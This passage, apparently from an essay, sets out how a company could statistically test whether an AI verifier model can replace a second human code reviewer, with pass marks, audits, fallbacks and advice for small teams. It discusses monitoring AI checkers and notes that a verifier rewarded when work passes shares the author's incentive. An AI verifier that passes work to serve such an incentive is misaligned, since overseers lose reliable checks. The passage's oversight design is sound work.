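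This saves most of the labelling. Suppose the first reviewer misses 100 flaws and the results are as follows.

| Flaws that the first reviewer missed | Number |
|---|---|
| Caught by the model and the second reviewer | 20 |
| Caught only by the model | 30 |
| Caught only by the second reviewer | 10 |
| Missed by both, so unknown to the company | 40 |

With 95 false alarms from the model and 20 from the reviewers, the experts have 175 changes to examine. At half an hour each, that takes about 90 hours.

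Only flaws that one reviewer caught and the other missed help to compare the model with the second reviewer. If the two were equally good, each would catch about half of these flaws. The company sets the pass mark in advance, requiring the model to have caught at least 26 of the first 40. An equally good model would pass only about 4% of the time, while a model that typically catches three quarters of such flaws would pass about 95% of the time. In the example, the model caught 30 and passes. With the model in place, 50 flaws would get through per 2,000 changes, compared with 70 before.

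The model fails if it caught 25 or fewer of the 40, even though 25 is more than half. It also fails if the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is above 10%. Here it flagged 95 of about 1,900 sound changes, or 5%, with an upper limit of about 6%. Finally, it fails if, in any class of error, the flaws only the second reviewer caught outnumber those only the model caught by at least five. Without this last condition, a model that is excellent at finding wrong symbols could replace the only person who notices misread requirements.

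The FDA lists five options for a company whose evidence falls short, and most of them apply here. The company can add other evidence so that its decision relies less on the model, test or develop the model further, add controls, try a different approach, or narrow or reject the proposed use. The simplest choice for this company would be to keep the second reviewer and use the model's flags as advice.

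A quality group or another engineering team should run the test, not the vendor or the team whose time the model would save. The group running it should write down the pass mark, choose the dates, hold the verdicts and appoint the experts. Ghanem wants the person who answers for the system to be independent of the team that builds or operates the models. Sion and April add that a verifier's goal should not depend on the author's success, since a verifier rewarded when work passes has the same incentive as the author.

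The comparison shows that the model beats the second reviewer, but it doesn't give the model's detection rate. To estimate that rate, the experts also audit 200 of the 1,825 changes that both the model and the second reviewer passed. If they find four flawed ones, the model caught an estimated 52% of the flaws that the first reviewer missed, though the true figure could be from about 33% to 71%.

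The test also cannot show how first reviewers will behave once no colleague reads after them. They may take more care or leave the work to the model. The company should therefore start by removing the colleague's review from a random half of routine changes, then compare how often flaws get past the first reviewer in each half.

Afterwards, the former second reviewers audit 20 passed changes a week, which also keeps them in practice. At the rate in the example, they would find about seven flawed changes in a quarter. If they find 13 or more, the company goes back to two human approvals. That would happen by chance in fewer than 3% of quarters if the flaw rate stayed the same. If the rate doubled, the company would have about a two-in-three chance of noticing within the first quarter. The company also goes back to two human approvals if the vendor changes the model or a new author model starts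 writing the code, until a new test is complete.

### Small teams cannot afford this

If a second approval takes 15 minutes, the company in the example saves about 50 hours a week and recovers the time spent on the test within a month. A team that merges 20 routine changes a week would save five hours and need almost two years to collect the 2,000 changes for the test. A standard that only large companies can meet would leave small teams with either no verifier or an untested one.

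A small team could accept a looser test if a mistake would do little harm. It could look at ten flaws that only one of the two checkers caught and require the model to have caught at least seven. A model only as good as the other checker would pass 17% of the time, but the test would take only about six months. Teams that use the same author model and write similar software can also pool their results. Ten such teams could finish the full test in ten weeks, although the pooled result might not hold for a team whose code is unusual.

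A small team can also reduce what it has to prove. It can require the author to supply evidence that conventional software can check, such as a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The first reviewer then has to judge whether the test captures the requirement, which is usually quicker than reading all the code. Or the team can limit the damage from a missed flaw by releasing each change to 1% of users and undoing it automatically if errors increase. This works for flaws that cause crashes, but not for a slightly wrong invoice total, which would not register as an error.

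If none of this is practical, the team can still use the model as advice. That requires little more than a record of how often the model's flags were right and some check that people are still reviewing the work themselves.

### Models change faster than anyone can test them

A vendor may release a better model before a ten-week test of the old one has finished. The company can keep the tested version for as long as the vendor offers it and run the new version overnight on the 2,000 stored changes. The experts know of 60 flaws in those changes, but they know of 30 only because the old model found them, so the list favors the old model. If the old version caught 50 of the 60 and the new one catches 45, the new one may still be better, because it may have found some of the 40 flaws that nobody knew about. The experts have to examine its new flags before they compare the two.

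A new author model is harder to deal with, because the company has to collect new work for the test. Until it has enough, it uses the fallback, and people give the second approval again. This is only possible if the company has kept enough reviewers who can still do the job. If it has not, it relies on the verifier more than it has documented, and the verifier should have met the standard for a sole check.

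Relying heavily on a model is therefore harder to justify when the author changes every few weeks.

### Delay has costs too

While a company tests a better verifier, it keeps using the worse process. In the example, the second reviewers miss 20 more flaws per 2,000 changes than the model would. But the company can also act on the model's flags during the test, once the second reviewers have recorded their verdicts. Together, the reviewers and the model catch 60 of the 100 flaws, more than either does alone. The test then delays only the saving in reviewers' time, about 500 hours over ten weeks.

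The objection is stronger where nobody has time for human review. If attackers are already using a security hole, a fix can't wait two days for a second approval. Ghanem would let the system act at once within limits a responsible person has set in advance, provided the action is reversible and people audit a sample afterwards. Ghanem also argues that requiring human approval is not automatically safer. People who have to approve many actions stop checking properly, and a sampled audit of a well-limited system may catch more errors. Ghanem presents this last point as a hypothesis that needs testing, and the company in the example could test it with its own audits.

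Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes a similar trade in an August discussion paper from the FDA's device centre. The centre is considering accepting more uncertainty before it approves medical devices that use generative AI, in return for more monitoring afterwards. The monitoring could include repeated benchmark tests and clinicians' reviews of a sample of outputs. For a verifier, this trade makes sense only if the monitoring covers work that the verifier passed.
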